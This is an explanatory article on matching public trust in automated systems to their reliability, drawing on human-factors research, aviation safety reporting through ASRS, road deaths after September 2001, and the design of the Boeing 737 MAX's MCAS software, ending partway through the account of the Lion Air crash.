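# Matching public trust in automated systems to how reliable they are

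## What it means for trust to match reliability

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust an automated system and how well it works. The idea comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with one another, and psychologists later tested this on volunteers running simulated industrial plants. Researchers have since applied the idea to medical software, cars and chatbots.

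Research on matching trust to reliability was prompted by cases where people trusted automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept trusting a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. A campaign to raise trust in automation would have suited the paper mills but made matters worse on the ship.

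### Trust, reliance and reliability

Much of the later literature takes its definitions from Lee and See. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to a bad one. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system reports or does. Trust tends to lead to reliance, but reliance also depends on circumstances. A pilot who trusts an autopilot may have no time to engage it, and a clerk who distrusts the office software may have to use it anyway.

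In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people took advice from AI. They warn that measuring people's trust is of little help in determining whether they accept good advice and reject bad advice. Counting how often people follow the advice is not much better, since someone who always follows a very accurate system will score well without judging any of its advice.

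A system's reliability is how often it does its task correctly under stated conditions, and it can depend heavily on those conditions. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and stays silent in 99% of the hours without one. If one hour in a thousand has a fault, then over a million hours the alarm sounds correctly 990 times and falsely 9,990 times. About ten in every eleven alarms are false, so a crew that learns to ignore them is responding to its experience.

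In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and wrote that designers often bring this about by setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how well people can do what remains of it. Later experimenters named two habits that contribute to these failures. Automation bias is following a machine's suggestion when other available evidence contradicts it, and algorithm aversion is avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even where it does better than a person.

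Lee and See connect misuse and disuse to calibration, which is how closely a person's trust matches the system's capabilities. Too much trust for those capabilities is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and too little is undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust"), which can lead to disuse. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between systems, or between situations, that differ in reliability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, perfect calibration is the diagonal. Poor resolution is a nearly flat line, because a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow band of trust. That line can still cross the diagonal, and trust matches capability at that point.

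Trust can also be more or less specific. A person may trust a whole system or just one of its functions, and that trust may follow the system's present condition or only its long-run record. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer whose trust has high functional specificity. The lawyer knows which tasks a legal AI tool does well and which it does poorly, and checks its output accordingly.

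### Two systems and four people

An example shows why resolution matters. Two systems answer the same kind of question, and one is right 99% of the time and the other 70%, for an average of 84.5%. Each system answers 100 questions, and four people decide whether to accept its answers or work them out themselves. The believer trusts both systems fully, the refuser trusts neither, the averager thinks each is right 84.5% of the time, and the sorter knows the true accuracy of each. Each person accepts a system's answers if they think it is more accurate than they are.

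Suppose all four are right 80% of the time when they work alone. The believer accepts everything and makes 31 errors, 1 from the better system and 30 from the worse. The refuser avoids those errors but also rejects 169 right answers, and makes 40 errors working alone. The averager compares the systems' average accuracy of 84.5% with 80%, accepts everything, and also makes 31 errors. The sorter accepts the better system's answers, does the other 100 questions alone, and makes 1 + 20 = 21 errors. If all four were right 90% of the time alone, the averager would reject everything, as the refuser does.

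| Person | Trust in the 99% system | Trust in the 70% system | Errors in 200, if right 80% of the time alone | Errors in 200, if right 90% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 100% | 100% | 31 | 31 |
| Refuser | 0% | 0% | 40 | 20 |
| Averager | 84.5% | 84.5% | 31 | 20 |
| Sorter | 99% | 70% | 21 | 11 |

The averager's trust is exactly right on average because it is 14.5 points too low for one system and 14.5 points too high for the other. This is enough for the averager to always choose the better of the two blanket policies, accepting everything or refusing everything, but never to do better than that policy. If the task is to choose one of the two systems, the averager can only pick at random and should expect 15.5 errors in a hundred questions, compared with 1 for the sorter.

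Even with a single system, people can rely on it the right amount overall but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use three scores to measure how much people rely on an AI separately from where they rely on it. R is the best score anyone could get by choosing between the human's answer and the AI's. B is the score people in an experiment got. Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as those people did. The reliance loss, R − Rᵐ, is the score lost by following the AI too much or too little overall. The discrimination loss, Rᵐ − B, is the score lost by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between R and the better of the human-alone and AI-alone scores, so that results from different experiments can be compared. In the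 two-system example, a person with 80% accuracy who accepted a random half of each system's answers would accept as many answers as the sorter does but make 35.5 errors instead of 21.

Guo and colleagues applied their measure to an earlier experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants answered with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original experimenters suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis showed that people did rely on it too much, but that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from choosing poorly which questions to take the AI's answer on, so trusting it less overall would have barely helped.

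### What trust rests on

A person can also arrive at the right level of trust by luck, so the grounds of the trust matter. Lee and See sort these into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, now and in the past. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for, and whether people are using it for that. A driver might trust automatic braking because it has worked before, because she understands how the radar finds an obstacle, or because the maker designed it for city streets and she is on one. People also infer one ground from another, for instance by guessing how well a system performs from its purpose. Lee and See report that trust tends to be fragile when it has only one ground and sturdier when it has several.

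*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) adds a condition about what causes trust. It uses the word "contract" for a stated thing that people trust a system to do, such as predicting correctly or treating people of different races alike. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is able to keep it. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and otherwise unwarranted. One example is a program with a polished interface. Projects with large budgets tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so people who trust polished programs will often be right. But they would trust a worse model just as much if it had the same interface, so their trust is unwarranted even when the model is excellent and the trust is never betrayed.

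The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust in a system, change the system's real quality, and measure their trust again. They can change the quality by handicapping the system or by swapping in one that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

This test is hard to pass when failures are rare. Suppose engineers quietly degrade the 99% system to 97%, which triples its errors. Someone who uses the worse version 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing no error, compared with 82% for the original, so more than half of its users would have seen nothing to lower their trust, however attentive they were. Personal experience is therefore a poor source of warranted trust at that level of reliability. An error count over many thousands of uses would be a better source, provided somebody keeps one and users hear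 about it.

### What the public has to go on

Pilots and plant operators are in a good position to form warranted trust because they train on one system, use it for hundreds of hours, see some of its failures and can usually switch it off. Most members of the public have none of these advantages. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public are mostly subject to AI rather than users of it, as when a lender scores a loan application by computer. People often do not know that a system is involved, could not assess it if they did, and cannot decline its use.

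The remaining evidence is second-hand. Lee and See count reputation and gossip among the influences on trust, and observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Jacovi and colleagues allow for trust by proxy, in which a non-expert relies on the opinion of an expert who has examined the system. News of accidents also affects trust. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) note in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that people who lack a working understanding of a system fall back on prior attitudes and superficial cues. There is little direct evidence about daily life. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 studies that tried to calibrate people's trust and found no field studies, only online and laboratory ones, often with students.

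Knowles and Richards conclude that the public places its trust in the institution around AI, meaning the rules that developers must follow and the means of enforcing them. They argue that people will have good reason to withhold trust until the rules and enforcement visibly work. British opinion is consistent with this. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. People may be wrong, though, about what would make them more comfortable.

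People who base their trust on an institution trust every system equally, which makes them averagers in the two-system example. This serves them well only if the institution screens out unreliable systems. If a regulator takes the 70% system off the market, people who trust whatever is on sale get the 99% one, and their trust is close to calibrated. It is also warranted, provided the regulator would have caught a worse system. If the regulator passed everything, people might trust just as much and have no way to notice the difference.

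### More trust or better-placed trust

Developers and governments often treat low trust as an obstacle to adoption and higher trust as the solution. In her TED talk *What we don't understand about trust* (2013), the philosopher Onora O'Neill called more trust a stupid aim and argued instead for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". Savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted him too much.

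O'Neill had set out the reasoning at more length in a March 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Wrongly refusing trust also does harm, as when parents who mistrusted the MMR vaccine left children open to measles. Polls are little help in deciding whom to trust. In a 2007 poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists, but such answers express a uniform attitude to a type of person. A patient needs to judge one doctor and one claim, and evidence can show that judgement to be wrong. Nor can anyone infer trustworthiness from other people's trust, since, as O'Neill remarks, fifty thousand buyers of a biscuit can be mistaken.

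The same reasoning applies to polls about AI. If 40% of people say they trust AI, we can't tell whether that figure is too high or too low without knowing which systems they have in mind and how reliable those systems are. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes many experiments on similar grounds, because they record trust as a single overall rating even though calibration is a relation between trust and performance.

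O'Neill accepts that strangers to a profession must judge it by indirect evidence, such as audits and inspectors' reports, but she worries that much of this evidence is useless to them. Medical consent forms, for example, are so long and technical that patients sign without understanding them, and even if the doctor is entirely trustworthy, patients can't tell that from the form. She points out that polls showed trust falling during two or three decades of stricter accountability. This proves little by itself since, as she acknowledges, those decades also had real scandals. But it weakens the assumption that publishing more information will be enough, even if only specialists can understand it.

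### An objection to calibration as a goal

O'Neill's argument assumes that trust can be well or badly placed, and so that there is some fact for it to match. In October 2026, Benk and Sokol challenged that assumption in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* for many of the decisions that people now make with AI. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a thunderstorm on the way. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The recommendation was correct and the hiker was right to believe it, but this leaves almost entirely open whether the decision was good. Waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or calling a more experienced hiker might each have been wiser. Benk and Sokol argue that trusting a tool means delegating to it, and that delegating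 is only one way to handle uncertainty.

The story rests on a distinction from decision theory. A problem is small-world if its goals, options and possible outcomes are well defined, even if some of the probabilities are not yet known, and large-world if some of these are unknown and perhaps unknowable. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense only in a small world, where the options are already fixed and someone can judge whether the system's output was correct by a standard that doesn't change. Much medical, legal and personal advice does not meet those conditions. An AI adviser may even change what its user wants, which changes the benchmark for judging its advice. Benk and Sokol grant that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success, however sound the process behind it.

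A defender of calibration can concede much of this and still keep it as the goal for many of the systems that worry the public. There are right answers about whether an instrument reads accurately, an accounting program adds correctly or a car hits something, though finding them may take an investigation. The hiker is also a weaker counterexample than it first appears. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the tool kept a contract to find the shorter path, but the hiker relied on it for a different contract, getting through a storm unhurt, which nobody had shown it could keep. In Lee and See's terms, the hiker's trust lacked functional specificity and went beyond the tool's purpose. Calibration can therefore explain what went wrong, but Benk and Sokol seem to be right that it would not have prompted the hiker to ask a better question at the fork.

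When the results of a decision come late, partial checks can be made earlier. For company leaders, *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) recommends testing assumptions and the quality of evidence early, since a strategy's success may not show for years. For legal work, *From Process to Evidence* proposes measuring how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, for each tool and task. Citations in a brief can be checked this way because whether a cited case exists does not depend on what the court eventually decides. Benk and Sokol object that formal measures of this kind, including Guo and colleagues', work only after somebody has settled what the problem is. This objection matters little for checkable citations but much more for an adviser that alters its user's goals, because neither early checks nor acceptance rates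 can restore a fixed standard there.

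## Airline safety: how reporting accidents and near misses earned trust

Airline reliability is unusually easy to state because a flight either arrives safely or doesn't, and airlines count their flights. Passengers rely on the crew, mechanics and air traffic controllers as well as the aircraft and its autopilot. But failures are now too rare for passengers to judge reliability from their own flights. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), puts the world rate for 2021 to 2025 at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. At that rate, someone who takes a hundred flights in a lifetime has about one chance in 56,000 of being on a flight that has a fatal accident.

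Passengers therefore depend on the people who do see failures to report them. In the early 1970s, an American crew that narrowly avoided an accident might tell only its own airline.

### The near miss that never reached TWA

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was approaching Dulles Airport near Washington in cloud. A controller cleared it for the approach, and the crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. The aircraft was about 40 miles from the airport when it began to descend, according to *Boeing 727-231*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The minimum altitude there was 3,400 feet. The captain noticed that figure on the approach chart on the way down, but the aircraft kept descending and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people aboard.

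Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. United, which had an anonymous safety programme, heard of the incident and warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, praised the programme but found it "most unfortunate" that the incident had not led to a wider warning (quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*).

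About five months after the crash, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report safety problems directly to it. But a pilot who reported a mistake might be confessing a violation to the agency that could suspend the pilot's licence. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* notes that the FAA recognized its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA asked NASA, which employed aviation researchers but had no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which had to win the trust of pilots rather than passengers, opened on 15 April 1976.

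### From a pilot's mistake to a warning

A captain who misreads a chart and descends below the assigned altitude without hurting anyone can report the event to NASA online or on a paper form. The current rules, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), let anyone submit a report, including other people who saw the event. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,418 from other civilian pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants, and a combined 759 from controllers, mechanics and dispatchers.

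The captain also has a selfish reason to file. If the FAA learns of the descent some other way, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine the captain or suspend his or her licence if certain conditions hold. The captain must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she knew or should have known of it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not reveal a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the captain in violation during the previous five years. The FAA cannot use the report as evidence against the captain.

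This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names still attached.

Two analysts read each eligible report within five working days. The analysts are active or retired pilots and former controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. An analyst may call the captain to clear up a detail. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the captain's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and they destroy the original report after the analysis. In 2021 the FAA wrote that confidentiality had not been breached since NASA took charge.

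If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an anonymous alert to whoever can act on it, since ASRS has no power to correct anything itself. Urgent matters go out in an alert bulletin and others in a "For Your Information" notice, and staff discuss some of them in a monthly teleconference with the FAA. After a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, an airport representative promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another notice that year led the FAA to find a chart that gave a different direction for a holding pattern than the controllers' chart did. Most such fixes are minor, but Flight 514 crashed after a misunderstanding about an altitude on a chart.

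ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Railways, hospitals and fire services have borrowed from the ASRS design, which is also an obvious model for AI incident reporting.

### Why more reports can mean less danger

Reports to ASRS fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet and there were fewer flights. The fall therefore does not mean that flying became 39% safer. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, which for airlines usually means the number of flights.

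Dividing reports by flights would still not give the rate of near misses, because nobody knows what share of near misses people report. For example, two airlines might have the same number of flights, but crews at one report half of their 100 near misses while crews at the other report a tenth of their 200. The safer airline would then produce 50 reports and the more dangerous one 20. When the number of reports rose to 106,087 in 2023, NASA took the increase as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but a rise in hazards could also explain the increase.

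The reports have other biases too. The promise of protection gives a pilot who broke a rule more reason to write than one who merely noticed a faulty light. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that several people may report the same event and that NASA does not verify what they write. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so the number of records partly depends on which reports analysts choose. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF, 2026) similarly considers data from a voluntary programme for business aviation well suited to showing where risk is concentrated, but not yet good enough to measure how much risk has changed.

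These biases do little harm when the aim is to find hazards. NASA (2017) describes ASRS as a way to detect weak signals and generate hypotheses, which others can then check. A single pilot's report can reveal an error in a chart. In 1974, a report from the United crew might have prevented the TWA crash if it had been passed on to every airline.

### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

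Accidents are harder to hide than near misses, and they leave wreckage and flight recorders that investigators can compare with what witnesses remember. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators can do that separately. The reasoning resembles that behind ASRS, since people have a reason to say less if they expect their words to be used against them.

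Investigators' independence from the regulator also matters. The FAA employs America's air traffic controllers, so if it had led the inquiry into Flight 514, it would have been judging its own staff and procedures. The NTSB's investigation revealed the earlier near miss, and its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) came out within a year of the crash. Few passengers read such reports, but rival airlines, pilots' unions, journalists and foreign regulators can read them and object if one hides mistakes. This gives passengers some reason to trust findings they will never check.

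Many countries fall short of this standard. IATA looked at investigations from 2019 to 2023 and found that states had completed only 63% of the reports as the treaty requires. The share was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa, so travellers have the least public evidence about the region that had the highest accident rate in 2025.

### How far accident rates have fallen

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers most of the world's large commercial jets since 1959, though not those built in China or the former Soviet Union. It lists 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures. Only 31 of those accidents happened in the ten years to 2025, when the fatal accident rate was 60% lower than in the ten years before. IATA's figures include propeller-driven airliners and show a smaller fall of more than a third, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights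 in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

In 2025, eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights killed 394 people aboard. The year before, there were seven fatal accidents and 244 deaths, and IATA counts only one fatal accident in 2023. Counts this small vary a lot from year to year. If the underlying risk stayed at the recent average of six fatal accidents a year, chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year out of four. The last two years are therefore weak evidence that flying has become more dangerous.

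The totals also depend on what each organization counts. Boeing's figure of 67 deaths aboard jets in 2025 leaves out Air India Flight 171 because an international panel had not yet categorized the accident. The flight, a Boeing 787, crashed soon after take-off from Ahmedabad in June, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard. Including it would raise the ten-year count of fatal accidents from 31 to 32 and the count of deaths aboard from 1,115 to 1,356. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 11.8 fatal airliner accidents a year for 2020–2024, about twice IATA's average for 2021–2025, presumably because it includes more kinds of flight. Trends are therefore more reliable within one organization's figures than across several organizations' figures.

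Accidents of all kinds, most of them not fatal, have declined much less. IATA's rate for 2025 was 1.32 per million flights, almost the same as its ten-year average of 1.31. This is partly because of how IATA defines an accident. It counts an event if the damage exceeds a million dollars, or a tenth of the aircraft's insured value if that is lower. It has not raised the limit since 2005, so with inflation, less severe damage now qualifies.

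Accident rates also vary widely around the world average. Between 2021 and 2025, African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights, about 50 times the North Asian rate of 0.18. In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. This difference doesn't measure the audit's effect on safety, because careful airlines may be more likely to seek an audit, and IATA has an interest in promoting it. The difference can still help travellers decide how much to trust an airline.

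### What deserves the credit

Reporting cannot explain the whole decline, because much of it happened before ASRS opened. Boeing's figures show a large improvement during the first decade of jet travel, which ended years earlier.

There is a strong case that better aircraft have helped make flying safer. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* calls the new technology in each generation a key enabler of the falling accident rate, and the record of the Boeing 737 is consistent with this. Per million departures, the 737s of the late 1960s have had 1.76 accidents that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond repair, compared with 0.88 for the versions introduced in the 1980s and 0.16 for those of the late 1990s. The 737 MAX that followed, however, had two fatal crashes in its first two years of service. Newer aircraft have also benefited from better training, weather forecasting and air traffic control,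 so improvements to the aircraft explain only part of the difference.

The president of the Flight Safety Foundation calls terrain warning equipment, which alerts a crew flying towards the ground, a key contributor to the decline in fatal accidents. American airlines had to install an early version in the mid-1970s, just as ASRS was starting, so comparing crashes before and after 1976 cannot separate the equipment's effect from that of ASRS. There was also no obvious comparison group, because NASA opened ASRS to the whole country at once.

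Dividing the credit for the decline in accidents between reporting, training and equipment may be a mistake, because reports helped shape the training and the equipment. NASA says ASRS played a key part in the development, around 1979, of crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question one another's decisions. It also says the reports considerably influenced the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation at critical stages of flight, and contributed to the beginnings of the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. NASA is describing its own programme, much as Airbus is describing its own products, though it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that better aircraft and warning equipment account for a large part of the decline, and that reporting helped by an amount nobody has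 measured.

### Confidence after recent disasters

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. A week later the polling centre AP-NORC began interviewing 1,112 American adults, of whom 64% thought flying was very or somewhat safe, compared with 71% a year earlier (Associated Press story in Fortune, 2025). The difference is only slightly larger than sampling error could produce. The earlier poll is also an imperfect baseline, because AP-NORC (2024) conducted it just after manufacturing problems with Boeing aircraft made the news.

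Confidence in the federal agencies that oversee air safety also fell, from 62% to 55%. AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025) traces that drop to Democrats, whose confidence fell from 73% under the Biden administration to 60% under the Trump administration, so some of the decline was probably a response to who was in office.

YouGov (2026) is a better guide to whether confidence recovered, because it asked the same questions shortly before the collision, shortly after it and again in March 2026. The share of Americans who rated the safety record of US airlines good or excellent changed little and was 77% in the last poll. Fear of flying changed more. The share with no fear fell from 50% to 44% after the collision but was back to 49% by March 2026, despite another recent crash, at LaGuardia Airport in New York. Other surveys look worse. CivicScience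 found that the share of its respondents who considered flying "not at all safe" had risen from 21% to 30% in a year. In a survey that The Points Guy (2026) commissioned a year after the collision, 46% of flyers were somewhat or very nervous in the air, although most thought airline travel generally safe.

If people lost trust in flying, they did not fly noticeably less. Airlines worldwide operated 38.7 million flights in 2025, up from 37.9 million in 2024. In Britain, 62% of people told the CAA, the aviation regulator, that they had flown in the past year, about the same share as the year before.

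Most Americans are therefore broadly right about the safety record, and a single disaster did not change their minds for long. It is less clear that their trust rests on that record. By March 2026, 88% of Republicans but only 72% of Democrats rated the safety record good or excellent, though there had been almost no gap a year earlier. Both parties' supporters fly on the same airlines, so differences in reliability cannot explain the gap. People do seem to distinguish between parts of the system. In YouGov's *Air Travel* (2026), half of respondents called shortages of air traffic controllers a major problem, while 34% said the same of inadequate aircraft safety.

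AP-NORC also found in 2025 that people had the most confidence in pilots and the least in federal agencies, which run the reporting system and investigate crashes. Passengers can benefit from ASRS without having heard of it. Pilots trust it directly, and the 2.3 million reports are good evidence of that trust. If reporting has earned passengers' trust, it has done so indirectly, by helping to make crashes rare.

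### The road deaths after September 2001

People who trust flying too little can die because they choose a more dangerous way to travel. After hijackers crashed four airliners on 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Airline passenger miles were 20% lower in October than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) estimated how many people died because they drove instead.

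No agency records how many people drive instead of flying, so Gigerenzer looked for evidence of the switch in road traffic. In the eight months before the attacks, Americans drove 0.9% more than in the same months of the previous year. The increase was 2.8% from October to December and stayed near 3% until the following September, then fell to 0.5%. On rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, the increase rose from 1% before the attacks to 5.2% in those three months.

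Gigerenzer then estimated how many fatal crashes there would have been without the attacks. He took the average for each month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine, because the months of 2001 before the attacks had run slightly above that average. Actual fatal crashes exceeded this estimate in each of the next twelve months, by a total of 317 from October to December 2001 and 1,188 from January to September 2002. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, the 1,505 extra crashes amount to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 people aboard the four hijacked flights.

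The timing supports this explanation, since driving and fatal crashes both rose after the attacks and returned to normal about a year later. The size of the effect is harder to explain. Driving grew about two percentage points faster than it had before, and the country normally had around 3,000 fatal crashes a month. At ordinary levels of risk, 2% more driving would add about 720 fatal crashes in a year, roughly half of Gigerenzer's total. Interstates are usually safer per mile than other roads, which makes the shortfall larger. Perhaps the people who gave up flying were tired from driving unusually long distances, or some of the extra crashes had nothing to do with them. Gigerenzer acknowledged that a study of this kind cannot rule out every other explanation.

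The estimate of extra deaths depends heavily on the baseline. One alternative is to assume that the change in road deaths between the first eight months of 2000 and the same months of 2001 would have continued. That method gives 1,018 extra deaths for October to December 2001 alone, whereas Gigerenzer's implies about 336 for the same period.

Gigerenzer's first paper on the subject, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, covered only those three months and met a more basic objection. A reply, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, asked whether it drew a conclusion about individuals from figures about groups. National totals can show that people flew less, drove more and died more often on the roads, but not that the people who died would otherwise have flown. The estimate of 1,595 is still plausible, but it should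 not be treated as a count.

Later attacks had different effects. After bombs killed about 200 people on Madrid commuter trains in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they did not drive more and fatal road accidents fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spain's weaker car culture and better public transport may explain the difference. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) found that after the London bombings of July 2005, people used the Underground less and bicycle accidents increased. The harm from refusing a system depends on what people use instead, and long-distance driving was a particularly bad substitute for flying. Gigerenzer cites a calculation that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

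That calculation uses the ordinary risks of flying, but in October 2001 nobody knew whether more hijackings would follow, so travellers who stayed on the ground were not being foolish. In hindsight, they trusted flying too little, and some of them probably died as a result.

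## The Boeing 737 MAX: a good record carried over to an untested system

The Boeing 737 MAX had no safety record of its own when it entered service in May 2017. The FAA had certified it, airlines had known the 737 name for fifty years, and the previous generation of 737s had one of the best safety records of any airliner. Less than two years later, two MAXs had crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people aboard.

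The fleet had grown to 387 aircraft by then. If all of them had flown five times a day from the start, they would have made about 1.3 million flights. The real number was much lower, because most of the aircraft arrived later. Even with 1.3 million flights, two crashes is about ten times the previous generation's rate of aircraft losses. People who trusted the MAX as much as the older 737s were trusting it far too much.

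### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The fullest public account of the design is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to be cautious about its harsher judgements, but its main findings about the design come from Boeing's own documents.

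In 2011 Airbus was about to sell a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737 because it decided it had no time to design a new aircraft. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground. Even the old engines had only 17 inches of clearance, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward on the wings.

The change affected how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust now tended to push the nose up further, which could lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. In one manoeuvre that the FAA requires as a test, the control column also slackened when its resistance should have changed smoothly. Engineers tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When that didn't work, they turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation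 System (MCAS).

MCAS read the angle of attack from a sensor on the side of the aircraft's nose. If the angle was too high, the software automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots could bring the nose back up with switches on the control column, but MCAS would activate again because the reading was still false. To stop it for good, they had to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer and adjust it by hand.

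Faults in these sensors were a real possibility. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other ground equipment damaged them on American aircraft. Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker, and after the crashes it announced a redesign for the MAX that resembled the tanker's version.

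| | Air Force tanker | MAX as first certified | MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors that MCAS uses | At least two | One | Two, which must agree |
| Response to a high reading | Moves the stabilizer once | Can move it again and again | Moves it once if the reading is false |
| How pilots overcome it | Pull back on the column | Cut power to the stabilizer | Pull back on the column |

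### What pilots had been told

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had cut the power.

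The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. As with TWA Flight 514, the crew had not heard how an earlier crew survived the same hazard.

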